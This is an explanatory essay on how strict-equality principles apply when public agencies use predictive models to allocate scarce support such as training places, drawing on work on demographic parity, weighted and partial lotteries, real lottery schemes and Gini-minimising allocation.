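# Strict equality in the algorithmic allocation of scarce public support

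## How predictive allocation works and what strict equality means

Public agencies regularly can't help everyone who qualifies. An employment office has training places for only some of the newly unemployed, a housing authority has fewer flats than households on its list, and a welfare department has a fixed sum of cash. Caseworkers can choose who gets help, or the agency can draw lots or serve people in order of arrival. Some agencies now fit statistical models to past records instead, estimate some fact about each applicant, and use the estimates to help decide who gets support. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022) cites New Zealand's government, which used such models to select newborn children at high risk of maltreatment for preventive services. Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, point to employment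 agencies that have experimented with allocating help to jobseekers by their predicted risk of staying unemployed.

Strict egalitarianism is the simplest philosophical answer to how scarce goods should be divided. It holds that everyone should have the same level of resources, regardless of merit, need or efficiency. Getting a predictive system to follow this principle is difficult.

### The allocation problem

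For example, an employment agency might have X job-training places for n people registered as unemployed, where X is smaller than n, say 20 places for 100 people. The people eligible in this round are the candidates, and whatever the agency hands out is the support. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* lists the features that make the problem hard. The support is scarce and rivalrous, since a place given to one candidate is unavailable to the others. It is also often indivisible, since a fifth of a welding course does not bring a fifth of the benefit of the whole course. So for each candidate i the agency makes a yes-or-no decision, dᵢ, which equals 1 if she gets a place and 0 if she does not. At most X of these decisions can be 1.

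Some support, such as cash, can be divided, so an agency with a fixed sum could send out n equal payments. Scarcity also has different causes. The supply of Picasso paintings is naturally limited, whereas training places are scarce only because somebody chose, before any allocation started, to spend the money elsewhere. A rule for sharing 20 places equally does not determine whether there should have been 40. Candidates usually have no other provider, so a jobseeker turned down by the public employment agency cannot apply to a second one.

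### Prediction and decision

To choose among candidates, the agency needs a criterion, a fact yᵢ about each person that determines whether she gets the support. Sometimes the agency can look this fact up, but often it lies in the future. When a person registers, for example, nobody knows whether she will still be out of work in six months. The agency therefore predicts the outcome using the records of former jobseekers, for whom it knows both the characteristics v (such as work history and education) and the later outcome y. From these records it estimates a function φ from characteristics to outcomes. Applying φ to a new candidate's characteristics gives an estimate of her outcome, φ(vᵢ) = ŷᵢ. For a yes-or-no outcome, the estimate is typically a probability, such as a 0.7 chance of still being unemployed after six months.

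In the decision step, a stated rule θ turns the estimate into an allocation, θ(ŷᵢ) = dᵢ. Under the usual rule, the agency ranks the candidates by ŷ and serves them from the top until the places run out.

The agency still has to decide how to use the figure 0.7. One agency might give places to the people with the highest risk because they need help most, and another to the people with the lowest risk because they seem most likely to put the training to use. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* gives the example of a university department that predicts researchers' future h-index, a count based on publications and citations. The department could invite the top tenth of applicants to job interviews, on the ground that they deserve it. It could also use the same kind of prediction to offer a career support programme to the bottom tenth of its staff, on the ground that they need it.

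The case for treating justice as a property of the decision rule is that a prediction describes how things are or will be, accurately or not, while the rule expresses a view about who should get what. Kuppler and colleagues show what goes wrong when developers mix the two. Suppose employers discriminate against women, so that female jobseekers face worse odds of finding work. A developer who objects to this could constrain the model to predict the same odds for men and women, but the agency would then lose sight of the disadvantage it might want to correct. If the model were accurate and the rule directed training places towards people with poor odds, more women would get training.

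The steps are not quite as separate as this suggests, because choosing what to predict is already a moral choice. A hospital that wants to treat the sickest patients first might use past spending on treatment as its measure of need. Poor patients spend less at the same level of illness, so even a flawless prediction of spending would rank them too low. Choosing y is therefore part of the decision, and it happens before anyone trains a model. The form of the ranking matters as well. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) examines weighted and hierarchical ranking schemes and traces disparities between and within groups to how agencies build the schemes.

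In the prediction step, equality properly applies only to accuracy. Kuppler and colleagues argue that every candidate should face the same probability of a wrong prediction, since nobody deserves or needs more error than anyone else. A system could meet this standard perfectly and still distribute the support very unequally.

### Strict egalitarianism and the argument from moral equality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* states strict equality in its simplest form: every person should have the same level of material goods and services. In Kuppler and colleagues' version, an agency should allocate support so that as little inequality as possible remains in people's holdings. A person's holding is the amount of the relevant resource she already has.

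The argument for strict equality starts from the premise, shared by nearly all contemporary theories of justice, that people are moral equals, with the same worth and the same claim to concern and respect. Public support belongs to the members of a society jointly, so they have to settle its distribution together. Forcing a distribution on people who have good reason to reject it would treat them as less than equals. Any distribution therefore needs a justification that is reciprocal, meaning that nobody asks more of others than she would give herself, and universal, meaning that everyone affected has good reason to accept it. Anyone who wants more than an equal share owes the others such a justification, and without one the shares remain equal.

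This is a good argument, but it establishes only a presumption of equality, with the burden of proof on whoever favours an unequal split. A jobseeker with three children and no savings can say that she needs the training place more than a candidate with a year's salary in the bank, and many people would accept that as a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) lists the grounds for exceptions that philosophers usually consider: need, existing rights, desert, efficiency, and compensation for discrimination. Strict egalitarianism requires the stronger conclusion that none of these grounds ever justifies an unequal split.

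Moral equality alone does not establish that everyone should receive the same share. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* distinguishes the claim that all persons have equal standing from the claim that we have reason to reduce inequality in what they hold, and notes that moving from the first to the second takes a substantive argument. John Locke thought all people had equal rights, and the theory of property he built on that basis allowed large differences in wealth. Ronald Dworkin similarly distinguished treating people as equals, with the same concern and respect, from giving them all the same treatment. A doctor who prescribes the same drug to every patient gives them the same treatment without treating them as equals.

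According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on equality, no prominent author or movement has demanded strict equality, with the possible exceptions of the French revolutionary Babeuf and the playwright Shaw. The strict view matters to a public agency more as a baseline. When no candidate can offer a reason for a larger share that the others could accept, the strict view and a mere presumption of equality both recommend equal shares. How often that happens depends partly on what the agency knows, since a poor prediction of greater need is a weak reason for giving someone a larger share.

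### The same what, and when

Strict equality is incomplete until someone specifies what should be equal. An agency could try to equalise training places, incomes, chances of finding work, or well-being, but equalising one can leave the others unequal. For example, a place on a course is worth little to someone who cannot get to the classroom. Binns (2018), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, observes that most technical work in the field assumes that everyone values a given decision equally, which is only sometimes a safe assumption.

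Giving everyone an identical bundle of goods avoids having to compare different goods, but people with different tastes will want to swap, and the swaps leave them better off with unequal bundles. Strict equality therefore needs a common index of value, usually money, despite its faults. Versions of the principle also differ on when people must be equal. Some equalise what people have at a starting point and allow later differences, while others require equal incomes in every period. For a training scheme, the relevant moment could be the day the course begins or five years after it ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on distributive justice accordingly treats strict equality as a family of related principles.

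Strict equality principles have two main readings for an agency allocating support. One is equal treatment, which means that every candidate gets the same share of the support or, if it can't be divided, the same chance of receiving it. With 20 places and 100 jobseekers, a lottery can give each jobseeker a one-in-five chance.

Under equal outcomes, the agency allocates the support so that people's holdings are as equal as possible afterwards. It could compare the possible allocations and choose the one with the lowest value on some measure of inequality. A candidate's chance of receiving support then depends on what she already has and how much the support would add.

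The two readings differ greatly in how much prediction they require. An agency that holds a lottery needs none, because the draw selects the recipients. To equalize outcomes, an agency has to know how much each candidate already has and how the support would change that, and it can only estimate the change in advance.

### Why parity between groups is something else

Machine learning researchers have their own measures of equality, and it would be natural to suppose that a system which satisfies them is an egalitarian one. The best known is demographic parity, also called statistical parity. Write A for a legally protected attribute such as sex, and Ŷ = 1 for the prediction that leads to support. Demographic parity holds when

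P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a*),

that is, when the share of women who get the favourable prediction equals the share of men who do. The equation compares group rates. It puts no constraint on which women and which men make up those shares.

Parity between groups still allows different outcomes within them. Suppose there are two women and two men, and in each pair one person has a holding of 2 and the other has 10. There are two training places, and each would raise a holding by 4. Parity requires one place for a woman and one for a man. If both places go to the people who started with 10, each pair ends with 2 and 14, and the gap within it grows from 8 to 12. If both go to the people who started with 2, each pair ends with 6 and 10, and the gap shrinks to 4. Parity holds exactly in both cases, and the average holding is 8 for both women and men.

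Parity can even rule out the most equal result. Suppose instead that both women start with 2 and both men with 10. Giving both places to the women brings the four holdings closest together, at 6, 6, 10 and 10, but parity would require one place for each sex. Kuppler and colleagues raise the same difficulty about female jobseekers who face discrimination, because a measure that hides a real difference in prospects also hides the reason for giving these women more support. Parity is easier to reconcile with equal treatment, since a fair lottery gives each individual the same chance and therefore gives each group the same chance. But equal chances for groups do not guarantee equal chances for individuals, as the example of the two pairs shows.

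The problem also arises outside simplified examples. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018) applies inequality indices from economics to algorithmic decisions and shows that minimising only the unfairness between groups may increase total unfairness among individuals.

### The dispute over demographic parity

The literature disagrees on whether demographic parity nonetheless counts as egalitarian. Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, derive it from what they call collectivist egalitarianism. Binns associates parity of impact with equality of outcome and thinks it fits some settings, such as airport security checks, where social solidarity is a reason not to search one group more than another even if the underlying rates differ.

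In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) prove that demographic parity is equivalent to John Rawls's equality of opportunity if all individuals are assumed to be equally deserving. Rawls's ideal is that people with the same talent and willingness to use it should have the same prospects whatever their background. Heidari and colleagues add in a footnote that demographic parity can also be read as equality of outcomes, provided the prediction reflects the outcome.

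Kuppler and colleagues argue that demographic parity is not strictly egalitarian, because it equalises predictions only across selected groups. They classify it as luck egalitarian. Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are unjust when they come from luck and acceptable when they come from choice, so sex and ethnicity, which are matters of luck, should not affect the allocation. Kuppler and colleagues say that Heidari and colleagues agree, but the earlier paper lists demographic parity as Rawlsian and uses the luck-egalitarian label for a different measure.

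The luck-egalitarian reading has independent support. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) argues that one group is unlikely to justly contain more people who make a given kind of responsible choice than another group does. If so, a difference between groups is probably a product of circumstance, even if a difference between two individuals might not be.

Much of the apparent conflict between Kuppler and colleagues and Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) is over the word "strict". *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, the 2023 paper, describes enforcing group parity as "strict egalitarianism by default". It means that a parity measure captures only the gap between groups, so a developer can satisfy it by making the better-off group worse off. Kuppler and colleagues mean equality among all individuals. Both descriptions can be true of a system that requires equality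 between men and women but sets no limit on inequality among women. Demographic parity does not meet the definition that matters to an agency allocating support, which is that everyone should have the same.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, give the most useful account of how theories of justice relate to group measures. They argue that theories of justice mostly describe an ideal distribution among individuals, which no real system reaches, and that group measures check whether the departures from that ideal fall more heavily on some groups than on others. For egalitarianism, they suggest taking the average holding as the target and measuring how far each person is from it. In the example where the two better-off people got the training, the average is 8 and everyone is 6 away from it, with one woman and one man above and one of each below.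 The allocation passes the group check because the deviations are the same for women and men, but it is still the less equal of the two allocations.

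## Equal treatment: equal shares and equal chances

Equal treatment applies to each candidate individually, unlike parity between groups. An agency can pay out cash in equal amounts, but it has to allocate training places by lottery, which gives each of n candidates an X/n chance of winning one of X places. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* classes the lottery as second best. Equal treatment in the full sense means that everyone receives the same amount, and with 20 indivisible places for 100 jobseekers, that is possible only if nobody gets a place.

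### What the agency does not need to know

The best argument for equal treatment is that it requires the agency to know very little about each person. Most reasons for an unequal split rest on facts about individuals, for example that one jobseeker will stay unemployed longer or that another will gain more from a course. The agency usually has to estimate these facts, and it will get some of them wrong, which will harm particular people.

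An agency needs only a list of eligible candidates and the number of places to run a lottery. It doesn't have to choose an outcome to predict or learn from old records, which may reflect past discrimination, and nobody loses a place because of a model's error. It also doesn't have to decide whether a person with savings and a low wage is better off than one with a high wage and debts. In *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, Das (2022) sets lotteries aside when looking for useful roles for AI, because data-driven methods have most to offer where the allocation rule depends on the properties of individuals.

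A lottery still requires a judgement about who is eligible, which can matter more than the draw. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes how the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, a large hospital system, distributed its first 450 courses of a drug meant to prevent COVID-19 in people with weak immune systems. On a broad definition, more than 200,000 people were eligible, which would have given each a chance of about 0.2%. On grounds of medical need, the centre restricted the first draw to the 10,834 people with the most severely weakened immune systems, which raised their average chance to about 4% and cut everyone else's to zero.

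### Claims and the fairness of lotteries

A lottery produces winners and losers among people who may be exactly alike, so it isn't obvious why it is fair. The philosopher John Broome offered an influential explanation in 1990. Some reasons for giving a person a good are duties owed to that person, and Broome calls these claims. Two patients who need the same kidney and have waited equally long both have a claim to it. If one of them is a surgeon who would go on to save other people, that may be a reason to choose her, but it isn't a duty the hospital owes her. Claims can come from need, desert, rights or a debt of gratitude, and Broome gives no complete list. On this account, fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength.

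Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, illustrate the rule with money. Romeo owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60 but has only 40 left. The two claims are equally strong, so Romeo should repay the same fraction of each debt, giving 10 to Abram and 30 to Benvolio. The payments differ only because the debts differ. When everyone has an equally strong claim to the same amount, the rule gives equal shares.

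Fairness in this sense is purely comparative. Payments of 5 and 15 would be as fair as 10 and 30, and so would paying neither man anything. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, stresses that Broome treats the duty to satisfy claims at all as a separate requirement, which can outweigh fairness. Wintein and Heilmann make this duty part of fairness and give it priority. On their view, the distributor first satisfies claims as far as possible, then keeps payments proportional to claims as far as that allows.

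Suppose that two jobseekers have equal claims to one training place. If the agency gives it to neither, it treats them perfectly equally but wastes the place. If it picks one, it ignores the other's claim. A coin toss uses the place and gives both jobseekers an equal chance, though only one of them gets it. Broome calls the equal chance a "surrogate satisfaction", and readers disagree about what this means.

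Kornhauser and Sager (1988) put forward the view that a chance is itself a share of the good, so a lottery with two entrants gives each of them half a place. Critics reply that after the draw one person has a whole place and the other has nothing. Piller argues that Broome made the more modest claim that a coin toss treats the two people equally in its procedure but unequally in its result, and so only partly meets the demand of fairness. This reading is easier to defend, because the agency doesn't have to tell the loser that she received something. It also fits the view that a lottery is second best.

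Other considerations can also outweigh fairness. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, considers a choice between saving five people and saving one. He concludes that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that one should save the five without tossing one, because the greater good overrides fairness.

### Why Broome weights the lottery

Candidates' claims are seldom exactly equal. Suppose one jobseeker needs a training place very slightly more than another. If fairness requires equal chances when their needs are the same, it is hard to believe that this slight difference should leave the second jobseeker with no chance at all. Broome therefore proposes a lottery in which each person's chance grows with the strength of her claim. If three people have claims of strength 3, 2 and 1 to a single place, their chances are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

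Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, extend the procedure to several places. The agency draws one winner, removes her from the pool, recalculates the chances of those who remain and draws again. In the example, if the person with the strongest claim wins the first place, the other two have chances of 2/3 and 1/3 of winning the second. They set two conditions for a fair draw. First, a stronger claim must always bring a better chance, and second, every claim, however weak, must bring some chance. Serving people strictly from the top of a ranking violates both conditions because everyone below the cut-off has the same chance, zero. A plain lottery violates the first condition whenever claims differ.

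A weighted lottery departs from strict equality because it builds need and merit into the odds. On Broome's theory, a plain lottery is right only if every eligible person has an equally strong claim. A strict egalitarian who relies on Broome would have to defend that assumption, for instance by arguing that people have equal claims to public support simply as members of the society that pays for it.

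Weights also bring back the problem of information, because the agency must know how strong each claim is and, if strength depends on future unemployment, must predict it. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood objected in 2015 that calculating the right weights is almost impossible. Piller answers that some cases are easy. If one person put nine hours into a shared task and another put in one, the ratio of their claims is clear. Comparing the loss of an arm with the loss of a finger is much harder, and Piller would only put the stronger claim's proper chance somewhere between about 75% and 98%. Equal chances have the advantage that an agency with little more information than that doesn't have to invent a figure.

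### Hooker's objection and the partial lottery

The philosopher Brad Hooker objected in 2005 that a weighted lottery sometimes gives the good to the wrong person. Suppose you need a medicine to save your life, and I need it to save my little finger. If a life matters a thousand times more than a finger, a weighted lottery gives me about one chance in a thousand of getting the medicine, in which case you die. Hooker sees nothing unfair in giving it to you without a lottery. Piller suggests a cleaner case, because the two people in this one stand to lose very different amounts. Two colleagues finish a task early and one of them can go home. If one did nearly all the work, it would be unfair for a lottery to send the other home, even though the odds favoured the harder worker.

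Piller thinks that Broome can accept this. In deciding whether to hold a weighted lottery, the agency has to compare two possible kinds of unfairness: denying the weaker claimant a chance, and letting her win over someone with a stronger claim. When the claims stand at 51 to 49, taking away a 49% chance is a serious loss, while a win for the weaker claimant would hardly matter. At 90 to 10, her winning would be the greater unfairness, so the agency should help the stronger claimant without a draw. Broome did recommend lotteries only where claims are equal or roughly equal. This answers Hooker, but it means that weighting the lottery makes little difference, since a draw at 51 to 49 is almost a coin toss.

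Jain and colleagues turn the same idea into a procedure. The agency gives some places outright to the people with the strongest claims, then holds a weighted draw for the remaining places among those closest to the cut-off. Suppose it has 20 places for 100 jobseekers and randomises half of them. The ten people with the strongest claims get places immediately. Those ranked 11 to 30 enter the draw for the other ten places, each with a roughly even chance. The remaining 70 get nothing.

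This protects people with the strongest claims from bad luck, as Hooker wants, but it doesn't remove the abrupt cut-off. The person ranked 30th has about an even chance and the person ranked 31st has none, although their claims may be almost identical. The drop is about half as large as under a strict ranking, but Broome's argument about small differences still applies.

### The Swiss unemployment simulation

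Randomising some of the places makes targeting less accurate if the ranking contains useful information. Jain and colleagues measured this loss using Swiss unemployment records from 2003. They assumed that a person's claim to job-search help or training depends on how long she would stay unemployed without it, and that the programmes are meant for people who would be out of work for at least a year. They used the records of 78,294 people who had received no such help, because these show how long people stay unemployed without it. They trained three kinds of prediction model on 80% of the records and tested them on the rest.

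Overall, 44% of these people stayed unemployed for a year or more, so a plain lottery would on average have given 44% of the places to the target group. Giving places to the quarter with the highest predicted risk raised that share to 63.3%, averaged over the three models. The researchers then randomised half of the places. The eighth of candidates with the highest predicted risk got places outright, and the next quarter drew lots for the rest. This lowered the target group's share by only about 0.8 percentage points.

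The loss is small because the ranking does little to distinguish between people near the cut-off. Roughly half of the winners in the draw would have missed out under the strict ranking, so about a quarter of all places went to different people. An overall loss of 0.8 points therefore implies that people just above the old cut-off were long-term unemployed only about three points more often than people just below it. With a more accurate model, randomising would cause a larger loss.

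A lottery can also be based on whether people's rankings depend on the sample used to train the model. The researchers trained 11 versions of each model on random halves of the training data. People whom all 11 versions placed in the top quarter were served outright, and those whom only some versions placed there entered a draw, with odds set by the number of versions that did so. With random forests, one type of model, this randomised 32% of the places with a loss of 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 points when the same share was randomised near the cut-off.

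This is good evidence for a partial lottery but much weaker evidence for equal chances for everyone, which would have lowered the score by about 19 points. The simulation also measures only how well the places reach people who would otherwise stay unemployed, not how much the help would have shortened anyone's unemployment.

Jain and colleagues also argue for randomising because rankings tend to exclude the same people repeatedly. Suppose an agency runs five rounds, each with 20 places for the same 100 people, and anyone can win more than once. If the ranking never changes, 80 people get nothing in any round. With five independent lotteries, each person has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of missing out every time. Partial randomisation provides some of this benefit. In a separate simulation by Jain and colleagues, with a quarter of candidates served, giving up about two points of accuracy in selection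 cut the share of people rejected by every decision-maker by more than 20%, provided there were more than two decision-makers.

### Lotteries in public use

Oregon held the best-known public lottery of this kind, which allocated places in Medicaid, the US public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. The state had closed one of its Medicaid programmes to new members in 2004 because of budget limits, according to *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment in the United States*, from the research centre J-PAL. In 2008 the state found that it could take 10,000 more people. It opened a waiting list, about 90,000 people signed up, and officials judged random selection the fairest method that federal rules allowed, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*.

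Winning Oregon's Medicaid lottery gave a person only the opportunity to apply. The Overcoming Bias blog post *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* reports that 35,169 people won and that fewer than a third of them enrolled. The paper *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* (Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues, 2012) used the draw as a randomised trial and found that winners were about 25 percentage points more likely to have insurance in the following year. One of the researchers told ASHEcon, the American Society of Health Economists, that the state offered Medicaid to the losers after two years.

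In 2021, the hospital system in Pittsburgh considered serving people in order of arrival or relying on doctors to refer patients, and rejected both. Its advisers thought that neither method would give everyone a real opportunity and that both would probably widen health disparities. Staff searched electronic records for eligible patients rather than waiting for them to come forward. Each patient in the pool got one entry in the draw, or two if they came from a disadvantaged neighbourhood. State guidelines did not permit the direct use of race.

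As intended, the extra entry raised the share of winners from disadvantaged neighbourhoods, to 29.1% compared with 16.6% in simulated lotteries without weights. However, only 125 of the 450 winners received the drug. Another 181 declined it, 86 could not be reached, and most of the others turned out to be ineligible at that point. Black patients received 9.1% of the offers, against 7.1% in the simulations, but only 3 of the 41 Black winners received the drug, compared with 118 of the 402 White winners. People with an equal or even better chance of an offer can therefore still have a much lower chance of receiving the support. Later supplies arrived about every two weeks, and the centre repeated the draw among those not yet treated until it had offered the drug to everyone in the pool.

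In 2022, Minnesota used a lottery for COVID-19 antibody treatment only as a last resort. *Using a web platform for equitable distribution of COVID-19 monoclonal antibodies* (Leider, Lim and colleagues, 2023) describes a statewide website that referred more than 31,000 people for the treatment over 18 months. When supplies were adequate, every eligible patient got a referral. As supplies tightened, patients with higher clinical risk scores went first. When there was too little even for that, the state entered patients with a score of at least 4 in a lottery that gave higher scores better odds.

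Patients learned the result immediately, so staff reset the odds each day according to supply and expected demand, and held back some appointments for a second draw in the evening. They did not let people re-enter on later days, because that would have given more chances to those who got tested early. Patients at high or very high risk, excluding pregnant women, received 77% of referrals during the lottery phase, up from 43% before it. Some of that increase must come from the minimum score, which kept lower-risk patients out of the main draw.

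Of the three schemes, Oregon's came closest to equal treatment. Pittsburgh adjusted the odds by neighbourhood and Minnesota by individual risk, so Minnesota needed a prediction. *Lottery or Triage* reports that lotteries remain uncommon in health care and cites widely read pandemic guidance that recommends random allocation among patients with similar prognoses. This recommendation is close to Broome's condition that claims be roughly equal. Some American housing authorities also order applicants at random. *Local Housing Choice Voucher Distribution Policies Impact Healthcare Utilization* describes one that assigned about 3,000 applicants for rent vouchers random places in the queue.

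### Unequal starting points

An equal chance does not depend on what people already have. Suppose one candidate has a holding of 2 and another has 10, and a single training place would raise either by 4. If the agency tosses a coin, the holdings end at 6 and 10 or at 2 and 14. The gap is then either 4 or 12, which averages 8, the same as before. Dividing cash equally also leaves the gap at 8. A payment of 2 to each person leaves them with 4 and 12, although the richer one now has three times as much as the poorer one instead of five times.

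A defender of equal treatment can reply that everyone has the same claim to public support whatever they own privately, and that the tax system should correct private holdings. This is reasonable if the tax system does so. Another reply is to restrict eligibility to people in similar circumstances, as Oregon did by limiting its programme to adults on low incomes. The agency then needs to know only whether a person is above or below a limit, but someone just above it gets no chance at all. A third solution, Pittsburgh's extra entry, gives up equal chances. Adopting either of the last two means accepting that private holdings matter. Strict egalitarians whose concern is what people end up having, rather than how an agency treats them, will find equal treatment inadequate unless the candidates start out roughly equal.

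### Shares too small to help

Equal shares may also be too small to do any good. Suppose 100 households each owe 1,000 in rent and face eviction, and the agency has 20,000. Equal payments of 200 might not prevent a single eviction. On Broome's account of fairness, the households would still have been treated with perfect fairness, as they would if none of them received anything. An objection to this outcome has to rest on the separate requirement that claims be satisfied.

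The usual solution is to treat the money as indivisible, like a training course, because a household that needs 1,000 to avoid eviction can't prevent it with a smaller payment. The agency can then offer 20 payments of 1,000 by lottery among the 100 households. Each household has a one-in-five chance of receiving 1,000, so its expected payment is still 200, but 20 households keep their homes.

The agency now has to decide how large a payment must be to be useful, and equal treatment doesn't answer that. If landlords would accept 500, the agency could help 40 households instead of 20. It therefore needs a rough idea of how support affects a typical household, though it doesn't have to predict anything about a particular one.

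## Equal outcomes: allocating support to leave holdings least unequal

An agency that aims at equal outcomes would give the training place to the candidate with holdings of 2 rather than toss a coin between that candidate and the one with 10, because helping the poorer candidate cuts the gap from 8 to 4. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* states the general rule that a candidate should get the support if and only if this is part of the allocation that minimises inequality in holdings afterwards.

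Under this rule the agency compares whole allocations. In an earlier version, by Kuppler and colleagues, the agency considers people one at a time, and a person gets an amount if, because of what she already holds, giving it to her minimises overall inequality. The two versions give the same result when there is only one unit to hand out. With several units, whether giving one to a particular person makes the group more equal can depend on who gets the others, so comparing whole allocations is safer.

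### What the agency needs

Write hᵢ for a candidate's holding and eᵢ for the effect of support, meaning how much her holding would rise if she received it. As before, dᵢ is 1 if she gets a place and 0 if she doesn't, so she ends up with hᵢ + dᵢeᵢ. The agency looks for the decisions that give the lowest value of

I(h₁ + d₁e₁, …, hₙ + dₙeₙ), with d₁ + … + dₙ = X,

where I is some measure of inequality and X is the number of places.

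Besides the holdings and the effects, the agency has to choose the measure I. It also needs a tie-break for allocations that are equally unequal, and the paper suggests a random draw. The last input is the full-use condition, which requires the decisions to add up to exactly X. Without it, an agency with one place for two jobseekers with equal holdings would minimise inequality by leaving the place empty. The paper adds the condition to avoid waste and the objection that equality is not worth having when it only makes people worse off.

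The usual measure is the Gini coefficient. To calculate it, add up the gaps between every pair of people, then divide by the number of people times their total holdings:

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs) / (n × total holdings).

The Gini index is 0 when everyone has the same amount. Aleksandrov, Ge and Walsh (2018) point out in *Fair Division Minimizing Inequality* that it equals 1 − 1/n when one of n people has everything, so its maximum among three people is about 0.67.

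### Three candidates and two places

*From fair predictions to just decisions?* illustrates the rule with three candidates and two units of support. One unit would raise A's holding by 2, B's by 3 or C's by 4. The paper shows the starting holdings as bars in a chart. The values used here, 2 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C, are a reconstruction that reproduces all three of the paper's published Gini coefficients. If both units are used, there are three possible allocations.

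| Who gets support | Holdings of A, B, C afterwards | Sum of gaps | Total holdings | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4, 7, 1 | 12 | 12 | 0.33 |
| A and C | 4, 4, 5 | 2 | 13 | 0.05 |
| B and C | 2, 7, 5 | 10 | 14 | 0.24 |

The agency therefore supports A and C, even though A would gain the least. Supporting B and C would produce the largest total. Supporting A and B would raise the Gini above its starting value of 0.29. The full-use condition makes no difference here, because the lowest Gini the agency could reach with a single unit is 0.18, by giving it to C.

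### Predicting two things about each person

In the paper's application to jobseekers, the holding is the probability of finding work and the support is a training place. The agency therefore has to predict both each person's chance of finding work without the course and how much the course would raise that chance.

The effect is harder to predict because it is causal. Every former jobseeker either took the course or didn't, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Comparing the two groups can mislead badly. If caseworkers sent their most motivated clients, those clients would have found work sooner even without the course.

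Körtner and Bach (2026), in *Inequality-Averse Outcome-Based Matching*, attempted both predictions for 62,475 people who registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. They estimated how many months each person would spend in work with a computer course, a language course, vocational training, job-search assistance, or no programme. They had to assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the caseworker's choice of programme was unrelated to how each person would have fared under each option. They also had to assume that everyone had some chance of each option, so that comparable people exist.

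They predicted the outcome under each option and corrected the prediction using the people who had actually taken that option. The correction gives more weight to people who were unlikely to take the option they took. Someone who attended vocational training despite having only a one-in-ten chance of doing so counts ten times, to represent nine similar people who didn't attend as well. The records cover past income, earlier jobs, qualifications and the caseworker's age and experience, so the first assumption is reasonable. It could still fail if caseworkers acted on impressions that they never wrote down.

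The estimated effects varied by programme and by jobseekers' prospects. Vocational training added 6.4 months of work for the quarter of jobseekers with the worst prospects and slightly reduced employment for the quarter with the best. Language courses added 1.7 months for the quarter with the worst prospects and 2.9 for the quarter with the second-best. Job-search assistance reduced employment by a month on average, and by 2.2 months among people with the best prospects.

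The full-use condition would require an agency to fill places even in programmes that harm people, so Körtner and Bach treat the number of places as a ceiling and allow anyone to go without. An agency that minimises inequality would still have to rule out harmful assignments separately, because it could narrow the gap by sending the best-placed jobseekers to job-search assistance, where they would lose two months of work.

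### When support does the same for everyone

If every candidate would gain the same amount and the agency hands out every unit, it can simply use worst-off-first ranking, which serves people in order of their holdings, lowest first.

To see why, suppose an allocation gives a place to a richer person r but not to a poorer person p. With a common effect e, they end up with hᵣ + e and hₚ, so the gap between them is (hᵣ − hₚ) + e. If the place moves from r to p, they end up with hᵣ and hₚ + e, and the gap is the difference between (hᵣ − hₚ) and e. Both quantities are positive, so their difference is smaller than their sum. The two people's combined holdings stay the same, and nobody else's holding changes.

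The move therefore has the same result as taking some money from the richer person and giving it to the poorer one. The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle requires that such a transfer reduce inequality, and the Gini satisfies it. The principle covers only transfers that don't reverse the two people's positions. If p overtakes r, the argument still works, because the lower of the two holdings has risen and the higher one has fallen by the same amount, and the measure doesn't depend on whose holding is whose. Each such move lowers inequality, and the agency can keep making them until no richer person has a place that a poorer person lacks, which is the worst-off-first allocation.

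For example, suppose support would add 3 to each of A, B and C. Total holdings come to 13 whichever two get it. The gaps between their holdings add up to 2 if A and C get the support, 10 if B and C do, and 12 if A and B do. A and C have the lowest holdings, so they are also the two chosen under the ranking.

An agency in this position needs to know only who has less than whom. It doesn't have to choose among inequality measures that satisfy the transfer principle. It also doesn't matter whether the agency measures inequality among the candidates or across the whole country, since the transfer is the same in both cases.

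### When effects differ

Ranking people worst-off first may not leave holdings least unequal when people would gain different amounts. Suppose D has 2 and would gain 6 from the only training place, while E has 3 and would gain 1. Giving the place to D leaves them with 8 and 3, a gap of 5 and a Gini of 0.23. Giving it to E leaves them with 2 and 4, a gap of 2 and a Gini of 0.17. To minimize inequality, the agency has to pass over D, who is poorer, because her larger gain would leave the two further apart.

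If an agency has one place for two people and looks only at the size of the gap in their holdings, the poorer person should get the place unless her effect exceeds the richer person's by more than twice the gap. D's effect exceeds E's by 5 and twice the gap is 2, so E gets the place. Few people would accept this result as just, but it follows from caring only about how close together people end up.

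Differing effects also make the best allocation harder to find. Choosing 2 of 3 candidates gives 3 allocations to compare, but choosing 20 of 100 gives about 5 × 10²⁰, which would take a computer checking a billion a second roughly 17,000 years. Aleksandrov and colleagues show that minimising the Gini is NP-hard when people can receive several different items and value them differently, so no known method solves every large case quickly. An agency handing out identical places, one per person, has a simpler problem, but it still can't choose recipients one by one.

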